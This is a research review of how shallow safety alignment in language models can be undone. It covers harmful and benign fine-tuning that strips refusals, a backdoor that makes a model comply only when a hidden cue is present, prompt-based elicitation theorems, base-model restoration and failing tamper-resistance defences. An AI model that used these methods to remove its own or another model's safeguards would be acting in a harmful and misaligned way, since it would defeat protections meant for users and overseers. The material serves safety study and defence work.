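Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, so their first word is often the same whether or not they go on to refuse. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) sampled replies to harmful requests from two models distilled from DeepSeek R1 (trained to imitate its output). The great majority began with a word like "Okay", including those that ended in a refusal.

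The first word still affected the outcome. When the researchers started the reasoning with a single safety-related token, the share of harmful responses on a standard benchmark fell from 37.4% to 4.5% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 49.2% to 20.1% for the 7-billion-parameter one. Longer openings, of up to eight tokens, brought little or no further improvement. This method resembles the refusal-opening control, except that the token starts reasoning about safety and does not commit the model to refusing.

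The decision to refuse may be present in the model's internal state before it shows in the text. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) studied four open-weight reasoning models of 7 to 20 billion parameters. A simple classifier given the model's internal state at the first token of reasoning could tell eventual refusals from compliance fairly well. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random refusal above a random compliant reply, was between 0.84 and 0.95. A classifier given only the token did little better than guessing. Once the first 20% of the reasoning was fixed, the outcome seldom changed. In such models, the KL divergence at the first position could be small even when a refusal is largely settled, because refusals and compliant replies start with the same word.

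The reasoning can matter more on borderline requests. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, sampled several chains of thought for each of 1,946 requests, then several answers for each chain. For some requests, the model refused after one chain and complied after another. They took 32 such requests for each of two models and traced when the outcome was settled. In a model distilled from DeepSeek R1, the first sentence of the chain often settled the outcome, and first sentences with nearly the same meaning could lead to opposite results. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, whose safety training taught it to reason about safety policies, the outcome settled gradually. Yamaguchi and colleagues chose these requests because the reasoning was decisive, so the results do not show how often that happens.

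The critical point can also come at the end of the reasoning. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) tracked an internal refusal signal in several partly aligned reasoning models. The signal persisted through the reasoning, then dropped sharply at the final tokens, which form a fixed marker just before the answer.

Developers can move the critical point by changing the format of the reply. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShallowDefend*, trained two tuned models of 8 billion parameters to assess the user's intent, state a decision to comply or refuse, and only then reply. Under the same instructions, the divergence between the models before and after this training was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and faded afterwards. When the researchers set the decision to "refuse" themselves, every reply was safe, even before this training, so the models could already continue safely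 from a stated refusal, as the base models could from refusal phrases.

### What stays available

Premise 2 of the reversal argument is that the base model's suppressed behaviours remain available in the tuned model because the two models are close. Shallow safety alignment is a different reason to think they remain available. The probability of a harmful reply is the probability of its opening times the probability of the rest given that opening. Training can make the opening a thousand times less likely without changing the probability of the rest. The whole reply becomes a thousand times less likely, but the model is still as able to write it as before.

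This depends on where the change is, and hardly at all on its overall size. A tuned model could be very far from its base in tone, layout and mathematical reasoning and still have refusals that rest on a few opening words. Another model could have a small total KL divergence that is spread evenly over its harmful replies. We couldn't tell from the overall distance in either case whether premise 2 is true.

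The evidence is strongest for chat models of about 7 billion parameters that refuse in stock phrases, and for the weaker readings of "available", which mean only that the knowledge and the ability to continue survive in the weights. It does not imply that the tuned model still produces the behaviour at any noticeable rate, since Llama 2 7B Chat gave no harmful replies to the 330 requests. It also does not cover every behaviour that alignment training suppresses, because a biased judgement or a false statement can appear anywhere in a reply, and the opening words may not reveal it. On Young's account, the training signal for such behaviours should be spread over the positions where they occur.

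Qi and colleagues also found that harmful fine-tuning changes the first few tokens of a reply most, which suggests that the same tokens matter when someone undoes the safety training. This finding doesn't show how many examples that takes.

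## How much further training removes refusals or restores the base model

Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. After six gradient steps (updates to the model's weights), its rate of harmful replies to the 330 requests in the HEx-PHI benchmark rose from 1.5% to 87.9%.

The last two columns below give the smallest KL divergence compatible with each rate, considering only whether a reply is harmful, as in the running example. In both columns, the altered model is the first argument of the divergence.

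| Gradient steps | Harmful replies | KL from the tuned model (nats) | KL from the base model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | 0 | 1.07 |
| 2 | 22.4% | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 76.4% | 2.67 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 87.9% | 3.32 | 0.10 |

The altered model's rate passed the base model's 68.6% between the second and fourth steps and kept rising. If the training had only restored the base model, the rate would have stopped rising there. More likely, the training removed the refusals but left the tendency to answer questions, which is weak in base models. Fine-tuning the Llama 2 7B base model on *LIMA*'s examples had likewise made it more harmful.

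Not every model overshoots its base. Gemma 7B's rate rose from 1.8% to 81.6% after the same kind of training, slightly below its base model's 85.4%. Even a matching rate would not show that a model had returned to its base. After four steps, the Llama model could be 0.01 nats from its base or hundreds of nats away, because the two-outcome count ignores tone, length, layout and every harmless request. Qi and colleagues found the largest change in the opening words by comparing the altered model with the tuned model, not with the base, so their result shows only a loss of refusals.

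Fine-tuning can also remove refusals selectively. In another experiment, Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat to comply with harmful requests only when they contained a hidden cue. The model gave harmful replies to 7.6% of requests without the cue and 90.9% of those with it. A fine-tuning service that tested the model only on requests without the cue would have missed most of the change.

### Training on harmless data

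Benign fine-tuning (further training on harmless data, with no intent to weaken safety) also erodes refusals, by amounts that vary widely. Qi and colleagues trained the same two chat models on three everyday tasks. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) aligned the Llama 2 7B base model with 10,000 examples, then trained it on three tasks of their own. The table gives the rate of harmful replies after each task.

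| Harmless task | Llama 2 7B Chat | Gemma 7B | Llama 2 7B aligned by Alssum and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising conversations | 23.4% | 2.0% | – |
| Writing database queries | 15.4% | 2.8% | – |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.9% | 66.0% |
| Writing Python code | – | – | 46.4% |
| Judging the tone of film reviews | – | – | 6.2% |

Gemma's rate stayed close to its initial 1.8%, while Llama 2 7B Chat's rose from 1.5% to as much as 23.4%. The mathematics row has the widest gap. Both Llama models had the same pretraining and trained on the same problems, but Meta's ended at 3.3% and the other at 66.0%. Meta's alignment training was much more extensive than the other model's single round on 10,000 examples, which may explain the lower rate. The two teams also used different training settings, harmful requests and judges, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

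Mixing harmful examples into the data had a more uniform effect across tasks. When they made up a tenth of the training set, the model aligned by Alssum and colleagues ended at 76.7% for mathematics, 86.9% for code and 78.3% for film reviews, which had done little damage without them.

Training on harmless examples can remove many of a model's refusals even when the examples are carefully selected. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) took aligned models that gave harmful replies to none of the HEx-PHI requests and trained them on the 100 harmless examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety training. These did less damage than 100 random examples, but the rate of harmful replies still exceeded 52% in every version tested.

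Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals in models that take spoken input. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), fine-tuning on harmless recordings raised the rate at which safeguards failed from single digits to as much as 87.12%. That was the worst result across three models, four datasets and two safety tests, and the researchers had filtered the recordings, so an ordinary customer should expect a smaller increase.

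These results also show a loss of refusals rather than a return to the base model. The 66.0% rate after mathematics training and the Llama 2 base model's 68.6% come from different sets of requests, so their closeness doesn't show that the training restored it. Learning to solve school mathematics also moves a model further from its base in that respect.

### Refusing less and doing more harm

A reply to a harmful request can be harmless without being a refusal, for example if it rambles, misreads the request or gives only innocuous advice. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) scored 91,090 replies to harmful requests with two tools, one that detects explicit refusals and one that rates whether the content is safe. Their results conflicted for 9,653 replies, about one in ten. In 92% of those, the first tool found no refusal but the second rated the reply safe.

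Compliance and harmfulness scores can move in opposite directions. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) tracked Llama models of several sizes through repeated passes over a harmless instruction dataset. For the 1-billion-parameter model, compliance rose overall between the first pass and the fifth while harmfulness fell. The scores agreed better for larger models, perhaps because small ones write less coherent replies, which are hard to judge.

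The benign fine-tuning figures in the table above are rates of harmful content, so they may understate how many refusals disappeared. Counting missing refusals as harm can overstate the harm, because heavy further training can produce a model that refuses nothing but can no longer answer much either.

### A search for the worst case

The experiments so far used a handful of models, and each team fixed its training settings in advance. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of tamper resistance that searches for the most damaging settings. It tested 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters: base and tuned versions of Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral, and five versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct with defences added by other researchers.

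Hossain and colleagues modified each model in nine ways. Six trained the model on harmful data, two trained it on harmless data, and one perturbed its internal representations while it ran, without changing its weights. For each of the eight kinds of training, they made 40 attempts per model with different settings. They discarded any attempt that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, by more than 10% of its original value, and kept the most harmful of the rest.

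The harm score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects both whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was, so it is not the share of requests the model complied with. For each of the 21 models, at least one modification produced a score above 0.74. Among the undefended models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the highest scores were between 0.86 and 0.90.

The six kinds of harmful training produced similar average scores, from 0.76 to 0.84. Perturbing the internal representations had a comparatively mild effect on the models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Training on harmless data also raised the scores, to an average of 0.35 for Llama 3 8B Instruct, but the search selected the most damaging settings here too. A developer who adapts the model in good faith has no reason to choose those settings, so 0.35 is closer to an upper limit on accidental damage than to a typical result.

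The cap on lost capability changes the results considerably. Without it, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%, where guessing among ten options gives about 10%. Such a model may comply with dangerous requests but could give little competent help with them.

The cap is imprecise because it is measured on only 560 questions. A score of 45% on that many has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, and the cap allows a loss of only 4.5, so a few attempts may have passed or failed by luck. Keeping the best of up to 40 attempts also overstates what a single attempt would achieve. Neither problem matters much for the main conclusion, because someone with the weights can try as often as they like, and the scores are far from what a resistant model would get.

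### Larger models

Hossain and colleagues also ran a smaller search on two larger models, using 30 attempts instead of the main benchmark's 40. For the first kind of harmful training below, they used 64 harmful examples instead of 1,350.

| Kind of harmful training | Larger model | Score | 8-billion-parameter relative | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Qwen3-32B | 0.86 | Qwen3-8B | 0.81 |
| First | Llama 3 70B Instruct | 0.93 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.83 |
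| Second | Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | Qwen3-8B | 0.89 |

Larger models did not appear more resistant to harmful training. Part of the increase in scores with size may come from better answers rather than fewer refusals, as it did among the smallest models. After harmful training, Qwen3-0.6B-Base scored 0.76 and Qwen3-8B-Base scored 0.84. They refused at similar rates (12% and 10%), but the smaller model's answers were vaguer and less convincing.

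Today's leading open-weight models are far larger than any of these. Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot AI published on 27 July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, 40 times as many as Llama 3 70B. Forkast reported that users could strip its safety behaviour with minimal fine-tuning, but based this on earlier research and not on a test of K3. The trend from 8 to 70 billion parameters makes the claim plausible. However, the download is about 1.56 terabytes, so fine-tuning may require a lot of hardware even if it needs few examples. K3 may also have refused fewer requests to begin with, since it helped with offensive hacking "without pushback" in an evaluation that Forkast describes.

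### Base and tuned models after the same treatment

If some effects of alignment training resist reversal, a tuned model should end up less harmful than its base model after both go through the same harmful training. In the benchmark, this happened with Qwen3 but not with Llama 3. The table gives a second evaluator's average scores across the malicious modifications, which Hossain and colleagues used as a check.

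| Model | Base version | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3 1B | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The second evaluator gives lower scores than the main one, but the difference within each of the seven pairs is in the same direction for both evaluators. For Qwen3 4B, the main evaluator's average scores were 0.84 for the base version and 0.76 for the tuned one.

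After harmful training, the tuned Qwen3 4B still refused 15% of requests, against 9% for its base version, and its answers were less specific when it complied. For Qwen3 8B, the gap in refusals almost vanished (11% and 10%). The tuned and base versions of Llama 3 8B both refused 10%, but the tuned one gave slightly more specific and convincing answers. So harmful training removed the refusals that alignment had added to Llama 3 8B but left some of its skill at following instructions. This is hard to describe as a return to the base model, because the altered model is willing to comply and follows instructions better than the base model did.

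Returning a model to its base can even reduce its harm score, as with Mistral 7B. Before any modification, Mistral 7B Instruct scored 0.64 and its base model 0.31. Hossain and colleagues read samples of the replies and attribute the difference to the base model's poor instruction-following, as several of its replies were incoherent. The tuned model also had few refusals to remove. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* left a later version of Mistral 7B Instruct out of its experiments because that version refused only 16% to 18% of a standard set of harmful requests.

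### Models with added defences

Developers can build defences into a model before release, but only two of the five defended versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct showed any improvement over the undefended model. CRL lowered the average score after harmless training from 0.35 to 0.26, but left the average after malicious modifications unchanged at 0.85. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, and the model with TAR still refused 38% of requests after malicious modifications, compared with 10% for the undefended model. However, TAR also lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score from about 45% to 18%, even before any modification. Some of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, but more lenient marking only raised the score to 24%.

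Hossain and colleagues then themselves applied each of seven defences to three models. Four of the defences left the average score after malicious modifications within 0.04 of the undefended baseline on Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Two others reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from around 40% to below 10%, yet these models' averages after malicious modifications were at least 0.70. TAR lowered the average on Llama 3 8B Instruct from 0.85 to 0.79 and had no effect on the other two models.

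Defences worked better against weaker attacks. Hossain and colleagues limited the harmful training to 64 steps, made only 2% of the data harmful, and tuned two of the defences for these conditions. With these limits, one defence lowered the score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, and the other lowered the score of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22. Against full-strength training, every defended model scored at least 0.82. How much further training a defence withstands therefore depends heavily on who tests it. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while the best result under independent testing was several hundred, still a large improvement on six steps.

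### What the altered models sound like

Refusal scores don't show whether a model has started to continue text like a base model, so Hossain and colleagues read ten replies from several models before and after one kind of harmful training. They sorted the replies from Llama 3 8B as follows.

| Version of Llama 3 8B | Answers directly | Continues the request, then answers | Only continues the request | Refuses |
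|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, before | 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Base, after | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Tuned, before | 5 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Tuned, after | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(One reply in each of the base model's rows fits none of these categories.)

The harmful training made the tuned model answer directly every time. In this respect it became less like its base model, which most often continued writing the user's request. The base model also became more like an assistant. Ten replies is a very small sample, and a direct answer isn't necessarily harmful, but this is about the clearest available evidence that a model can lose its refusals without returning to its base.

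None of these experiments tested for emergent misalignment. Their scores measure compliance with openly harmful requests, which base models often comply with already.

### An attempt to restore a base model

The clearest attempt to fully restore a base model came in August 2025, shortly after OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model, but not those of its base model. Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech and a researcher at Meta, set out to recover the base model (VentureBeat, 2025). He reasoned that if the weights still held most of the knowledge from pretraining, a small update might be enough to restore the base model's behaviour.

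Morris trained the model on ordinary web text, with no harmful examples or requests. He kept the original weights fixed and trained about 60 million added parameters, equal to 0.3% of the model's 21 billion, then merged them into the model. Training took four days on eight data-centre GPUs. It used 1,500 updates, according to his *gpt-oss-20b-base* model card on Hugging Face, compared with the six that removed most refusals from Llama 2 7B Chat. The updates differed in size between the two runs, so this comparison is rough, but restoring the base model's way of writing evidently took more work than removing refusals.

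The resulting model writes like a base model. When asked for the capital of France, it continues with more quiz questions, about the president of Peru and the largest desert in the world. It no longer reasons step by step by default, and it produces some content that the original model would refuse to write. In a short test with six books, it also reproduced passages from three of them word for word.

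Morris told critics that he had recovered the base model's distribution "with some error", but he did not claim to have recovered the original weights. The distribution is the more sensible target because many different sets of weights can produce nearly the same probabilities. Here, "return to base" means recovering that distribution.

The restored model kept much of its assistant behavior. When a prompt is laid out as a conversation between a human and an assistant, the model sometimes responds as a polite chatbot. It can still do reasoning tasks in OpenAI's original chat format, though less well, and the model card warns that it won't function as a base model in that format. This is unsurprising, because web text contains almost nothing in OpenAI's chat format, so the new training included few examples that would change the model's behavior there. The model may therefore resemble its base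 much more closely on plain text than in conversation. At best, the new training restored base behavior on some prompts and also reduced refusals. VentureBeat gives no refusal rates for either format, so the size of that reduction is unknown.

The size of the error is unknown too, because nobody outside OpenAI can compute a KL divergence from the unpublished base model. Fluent web-like text is by itself weak evidence that the model's probabilities resemble those of OpenAI's base model, since any model trained on web pages would learn to write it. The book passages are better evidence that knowledge from pretraining survived, because such a short training run is unlikely to have taught them. That supports the weaker reading of "available" in premise 2.

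Repeating the experiment on a model whose base is public would allow a proper measurement. A researcher could calculate:

share recovered = 1 − KL(restored || base) / KL(tuned || base)

The share is 1 for a perfect restoration and 0 if the restored model is as far from the base as the tuned model was. Because chat behaviour survived in Morris's model, the researcher would need separate figures for plain text, ordinary conversations and harmful requests. They would also need to give the true base model the same extra training on web text, to measure how far that training alone moves it. VentureBeat reported that Morris planned to continue with tuned models such as Qwen's. The benchmark by Hossain and colleagues includes four sizes of Qwen3 in both base and tuned versions, so the models needed for this test are already available.

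## Whether a prompt alone can bring back suppressed behaviour

The reversals in the previous section needed more access to a model than an ordinary user has. However, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues prove in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) that, under certain assumptions, some prompt of a few sentences will make a tuned model behave badly, however rarely it does so unprompted. The proof is short, and the result depends mostly on those assumptions.

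### The theorem

Wolf and colleagues score every sentence for some behaviour, such as politeness, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). They write the probability that the model gives to a whole text s as a mixture:

P(s) = α · P₋(s) + (1 − α) · P₊(s)

P₋ is an ill-behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of P₋ before the model has processed any text. The model behaves as if one component were drawn at the start, P₋ with probability α, and used for the whole text.

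They assume that P₋ stays ill-behaved after every possible prompt. They also assume that P₋ and P₊ stay easy to tell apart, meaning that in text sampled from P₋, each new sentence raises the log-ratio of P₋ to P₊ by more than β nats on average.

By Bayes' rule, once the model has read s, the odds that it is continuing as P₋ are:

odds = [α/(1 − α)] · [P₋(s)/P₊(s)]

Over n sentences of text from P₋, the log-ratio averages at least βn, so some text of that length must reach βn. For that text:

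odds ≥ [α/(1 − α)] · exp(βn)

The odds therefore become even after at most about ln[(1 − α)/α]/β sentences. With α = 0.001 and β = 2, the prompt has to supply 6.9 nats of evidence, which takes about 3.5 sentences. Each sentence multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4, so making α a hundred times smaller adds only ln(100)/2, or about 2.3, sentences.

At even odds, the model still behaves well half the time. By the theorem, a prompt of [ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4]/β sentences brings its average score within ε of the worst that P₋ guarantees. For ε = 0.1, that is 5.3 sentences.

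Wolf and colleagues extend the result to some common safeguards. With best-of-k sampling, the required prompt grows by ln(k)/β sentences, or 2.1 sentences for k = 64. A fixed instruction to behave well, placed before the user's text, counts as evidence for P₊, so the user needs extra text in proportion to the instruction's length. The model's own well-behaved replies earlier in a conversation have the same effect.

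### Measurements on Llama models

Nobody knows how to extract the two components from a real model. Wolf and colleagues therefore took two behaviours, "agreeableness" and "anti-immigration", and for each one fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B Chat to display its bad side. They used the fine-tuned copy as a stand-in for P₋ and the unmodified chat model as P₊, and estimated β at about 20 nats per sentence for agreeableness.

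They then had both models read text written by an ill-behaved copy, and measured KL(P₋ || chat model) as the text grew longer. If the chat model is a mixture, this divergence should start near ln(1/α), fall by about β per sentence and level off near zero. The measured curve had roughly this shape, and the fitted value of ln(1/α)/β was 3 sentences. The share of good replies fell after a similar number of sentences, and a fixed instruction to behave well delayed the fall by about one sentence.

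The estimates of ln(1/α) ranged from 18 to 30, which puts α between one in 66 million and one in ten trillion. Even so, a prompt of a few sentences was enough. The true α may be larger, because the starting divergence includes differences in wording between the copy and the chat model. The chat model was converging on a fine-tuned version of itself, so the experiment shows a loss of good behaviour, not a return to the base model.

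The estimated β was about five times smaller for the base model, Llama 2 13B. Wolf and colleagues suggest that RLHF may lower α while raising β, which would make bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring out with a prompt. For example, if training cut α from 0.1 to 0.001 and raised β from 0.4 to 2, the prompt needed for even odds of bad behaviour would shrink from 5.5 sentences to 3.5.

They leave this as a conjecture, and their results give it limited support. After a single sentence, the base model gave bad replies while the chat model still gave only good ones, so the chat model was not easier to prompt into bad replies overall. The two models also received text in different formats, which could account for some of the difference in β.

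*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) used a formula based on Bayes' rule to model how the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B pick up a behaviour from examples in the prompt. The tuned version had a lower prior probability of unsafe behaviour, but with enough examples the probability still climbed to a plateau. The paper concludes that alignment reduced the prior but left the behaviour as easy to learn from context as before.

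Arora and colleagues also trained small models from scratch on text from five artificial sources, so they knew the true mixture. A little fine-tuning on one source changed how heavily the model weighted each source but left its knowledge of them intact. More fine-tuning also eroded its knowledge of the other four, and larger models needed more fine-tuning before they stopped picking up those sources from context. Whether alignment only reweights a mixture may therefore depend on how much fine-tuning the developer does.

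### Whether a tuned model is a mixture

The equation for P(s) assumes very little by itself, because any probability distribution can be written as a weighted sum of two others. Wolf and colleagues motivate it by pointing out that training text comes from many sources, some of which show better behaviour than others. Their stronger assumption is that one component keeps producing bad behaviour whatever the prompt.

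No prompt can make bad behaviour more likely in a model that writes each sentence independently of the prompt and of earlier sentences, with a one in a thousand chance that the sentence is bad. This is true even though bad behaviour has a non-zero probability and good and bad sentences are easy to tell apart. The theorem does not apply because the model has no persistently bad component. Its chance of writing n bad sentences in a row is 0.001ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. If it had a component of weight α that wrote only bad sentences, that chance would never fall below α.

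The paper's abstract is therefore misleading in saying that the result covers any behaviour with a finite probability of appearing. Every behaviour meets that condition in an ordinary language model, because the model gives every token some positive probability. Even the theoretical optimum of RLHF can still produce anything its reference model could write. If non-zero probability were enough, the theorem would apply even to a model that no prompt affects.

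*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) defends an informal version of the idea that a model contains many characters. On its account, the model learns to simulate them during pretraining, and post-training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) adds evidence that context can shift the character even when nobody is attacking the model. Across 15,000 user messages per model, requests for bounded tasks and technical explanations kept models close to the Assistant, while messages that disclosed emotional vulnerability tended to move them away from it. Both works make it plausible that real models have other characters, but the theorem needs the much stronger claim that one of these characters would stay bad after any prompt.

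### Whether models weigh evidence as the theorem requires

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested whether models update on their context as Bayes' rule prescribes. They used data whose order carries no information, such as the results of patients in a drug trial. A Bayesian model's prediction for the next patient should stay the same, on average, if it first makes up results for several others. They found settings where this failed for Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, typically when the model made up a long run of results.

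This is weaker evidence against the theorem than it looks. A model that fails the test isn't treating each item as an independent draw from one hidden source, but it could still be a mixture in Wolf and colleagues' sense, because they allow components in which order matters. But the result undermines the simple picture in which evidence gradually reveals a fixed character.

Later results are mixed. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) found that models broadly followed Bayes' rule when predicting biased coins, and that most errors came from poor priors. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) accepts that models cannot make exactly Bayesian predictions, but argues that their predictions can stay close to a Bayesian reference in KL divergence. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), models without reasoning strayed far from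 the correct answer after a few observations, and reasoning helped substantially on one of the two tasks.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct check on the theorem's arithmetic in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They measured how often Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answered in line with five personas, three of them harmful, as the number of examples in its prompt rose to 128. Like the theorem, their mathematical model adds a prior to accumulated evidence, both in log-odds. Its predictions of how many examples it took for Llama to switch to a persona had a correlation of 0.97 with the observed numbers. The switch was sudden, so a language model that seems unaffected by a fairly long context may be close to switching.

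However, the evidence grew more slowly than the number of examples, which affects how much protection a small α gives. The table compares evidence of 2n nats after n sentences, as in the earlier example, with 2√n nats, chosen for illustration.

| α | Sentences to even odds, evidence 2n | Sentences to even odds, evidence 2√n |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3.5 | 12 |
| 0.00001 | 5.8 | 33 |
| 0.0000001 | 8.1 | 65 |

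With the slower growth, the first hundredfold cut in α adds 21 sentences to the required prompt instead of 2.3. Wolf and colleagues show that a suitable prompt still exists if the total evidence can grow without limit. If the total is limited, a small enough α protects the model against prompts of any length.

A good fit does not prove that the model contains a mixture. Arora and colleagues fitted four formulas to seven tuned models, and the average errors were all between 0.160 and 0.168, although only one formula came from Bayes' rule. Bigelow and colleagues also fitted averages over many prompts for known behaviours, but the outcome for a single attacker may be much harder to predict. Spelda and Stritecky prove in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety* that it can be impossible for someone who can only put examples in a model's context to approximate how many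 mistakes the model makes on restricted requests.

### Recovery and screening

The theorem guarantees only that the next sentence will be bad, and Wolf and colleagues judged each reply in their experiment by its first sentence. A model that can recover partway through a reply violates the assumption that P₋ stays bad. Suppose that before each sentence, a model in the bad character has a 20% chance of switching to the good one for the rest of the reply. Then even an ideal prompt cannot raise the chance of a bad next sentence above 80%, and the chance of ten bad sentences in a row is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. Models whose safety training mainly changed the first words of a reply have had little training in recovering partway through. Recovery also comes too late if the first few sentences already contain the harmful information.

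Wolf and colleagues suggest limiting the length of prompts, but a useful limit would be very tight. With β = 2, a model could resist a 1,000-sentence prompt only if α were about 10⁻⁸⁶⁹. They also recommend methods that control the model while it runs, such as activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state. Bigelow and colleagues found that steering shifts the log-odds by a roughly constant amount, within limits. In the theorem, this is equivalent to changing α, so a longer prompt can offset it. In their experiments, the model adopted the persona almost completely at long context lengths, regardless of steering strength.

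Screening the input changes the problem more, because the theorem assumes that the model receives everything the user writes. A prompt that supplies a lot of evidence for P₋ is, by definition, text that P₊ would be very unlikely to produce, so a screen can look for it. If a screen blocks every prompt with more than 3 nats of such evidence, and α = 0.001, the probability of the bad component can rise to at most 2%. Making α a hundred times smaller lowers that limit to 0.02%, so the limit again falls in proportion to α.

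Real screens cannot calculate this ratio because nobody has access to the two components. They use classifiers instead, which miss some harmful prompts and block some harmless ones. A screen on the output can also withhold a reply, whereas choosing the best of k replies always shows the user one, even when all k are bad.

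## Whether closeness explains the ease of reversal

Qi and colleagues removed most of Llama 2 7B Chat's refusals in six gradient steps. The popular explanation is that alignment had moved the model only a short way from its base, so a few steps could move it back. This is how many people understand premise 3 of the reversal argument, that a small intervention can bring back a behaviour that remains available. If they are right, models further from their base should take more training to reverse. Researchers have proposed several other explanations, one of which predicts almost the opposite.

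### Distance and effort

KL divergence measures how much two models' output probabilities differ. Weight distance measures how much their parameters differ, usually as the straight-line distance between them. Neither determines how much training it takes to turn one model into the other. They also don't determine each other. For example, swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with all their connections, changes the weights but leaves every output the same.

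Suppose a developer adds a component to a chat model that makes it write every reply in rhyming verse. A single weight turns the component on when set to 1 and off when set to 0. With the component on, the KL divergence from the original model might be 200 nats per reply, which is a large change. But anyone who knows where the weight is can restore the original model exactly by setting it to 0.

Suppose a model never saw any organic chemistry in pretraining but otherwise matches the original. If one prompt in 100,000 calls for organic chemistry, and the KL divergence is 200 nats on those prompts, the average over all prompts is only 0.002 nats. Closing that gap still requires teaching the model organic chemistry, which may take thousands of documents.

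Measuring KL on the relevant prompts doesn't reveal which model is easier to restore. On a chemistry question, the verse model and the model without chemistry are both 200 nats from the original. The verse model is easy to restore because its network still contains everything it needs to write the old replies.

Weight distance is not a much better guide, at least for unlearning, which trains a model to forget specific material. Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) had linked resistance to relearning with how far unlearning moved the weights. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, tested this link on small Llama models that had unlearned facts about invented authors. In the 3-billion-parameter model, two unlearning methods, RMU and NPO, moved the weights almost equally far (1.49 and 1.51). After further training, a score for how much of the forgotten text the model could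 reproduce rose from 0.05 to 0.76 for RMU, but only from 0.08 to 0.28 for NPO.

Across 30 models, the rank correlation between weight distance and the rise in that score was −0.36, where −1 would mean that greater distance always went with less relearning. Without the six models made with the researchers' own method, it was only −0.10. Chen and colleagues found a stronger correlation of −0.78, or −0.74 without those six models, when they measured whether unlearning had altered the weights that matter more for the forgotten material than for everything else. They explain that training can only move a weight if the training data activates the input to that weight, so changes to weights that other material hardly uses will survive training on that material. The argument is weaker when the further training includes the forgotten facts themselves.

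*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports that none of the unlearning methods it tested on Llama 3 8B Instruct could prevent relearning once the researchers tried enough learning rates. It also tested a defence that slows harmful training and concluded that the model's initial distance from the harmful objective had little effect on how well the defence worked. These results are about knowledge, and refusals may behave differently.

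### Elasticity

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) compare a language model to a spring. On their account, alignment stretches the model away from the behaviour it learned in pretraining, and further training lets it pull back. They call this elasticity and divide it into resistance, a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original distribution, and rebound, a tuned model's tendency to return to it. They claim that the more deeply a model is aligned, the faster it rebounds.

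Their theory treats a language model as a compressor, since a model that predicts a text well can also encode it in few bits. They consider a large pretraining dataset, a much smaller alignment dataset and a small amount of new data. Under their assumptions, as the amount of new data grows:

loss of fit to alignment data ≈ k · loss of fit to pretraining data

Here k is the size of the pretraining dataset divided by the size of the alignment dataset. The relation is accurate up to a constant factor. If pretraining used 10,000 times as much data as alignment, the fit to the alignment data worsens roughly 10,000 times as fast. In the spring analogy, the size of a dataset is the stiffness of a spring, and the change in the model's KL divergence from that dataset is how far the spring stretches.

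The theorem supports rebound less than the analogy suggests. It assumes that the model learns from all three datasets together, but real fine-tuning usually uses only the new data, so the training objective doesn't reward fitting the pretraining data. Even in the theorem, the model's fit to both the pretraining data and the alignment data gets worse. Alignment is lost faster than pretraining, but that is different from the model moving back towards its base.

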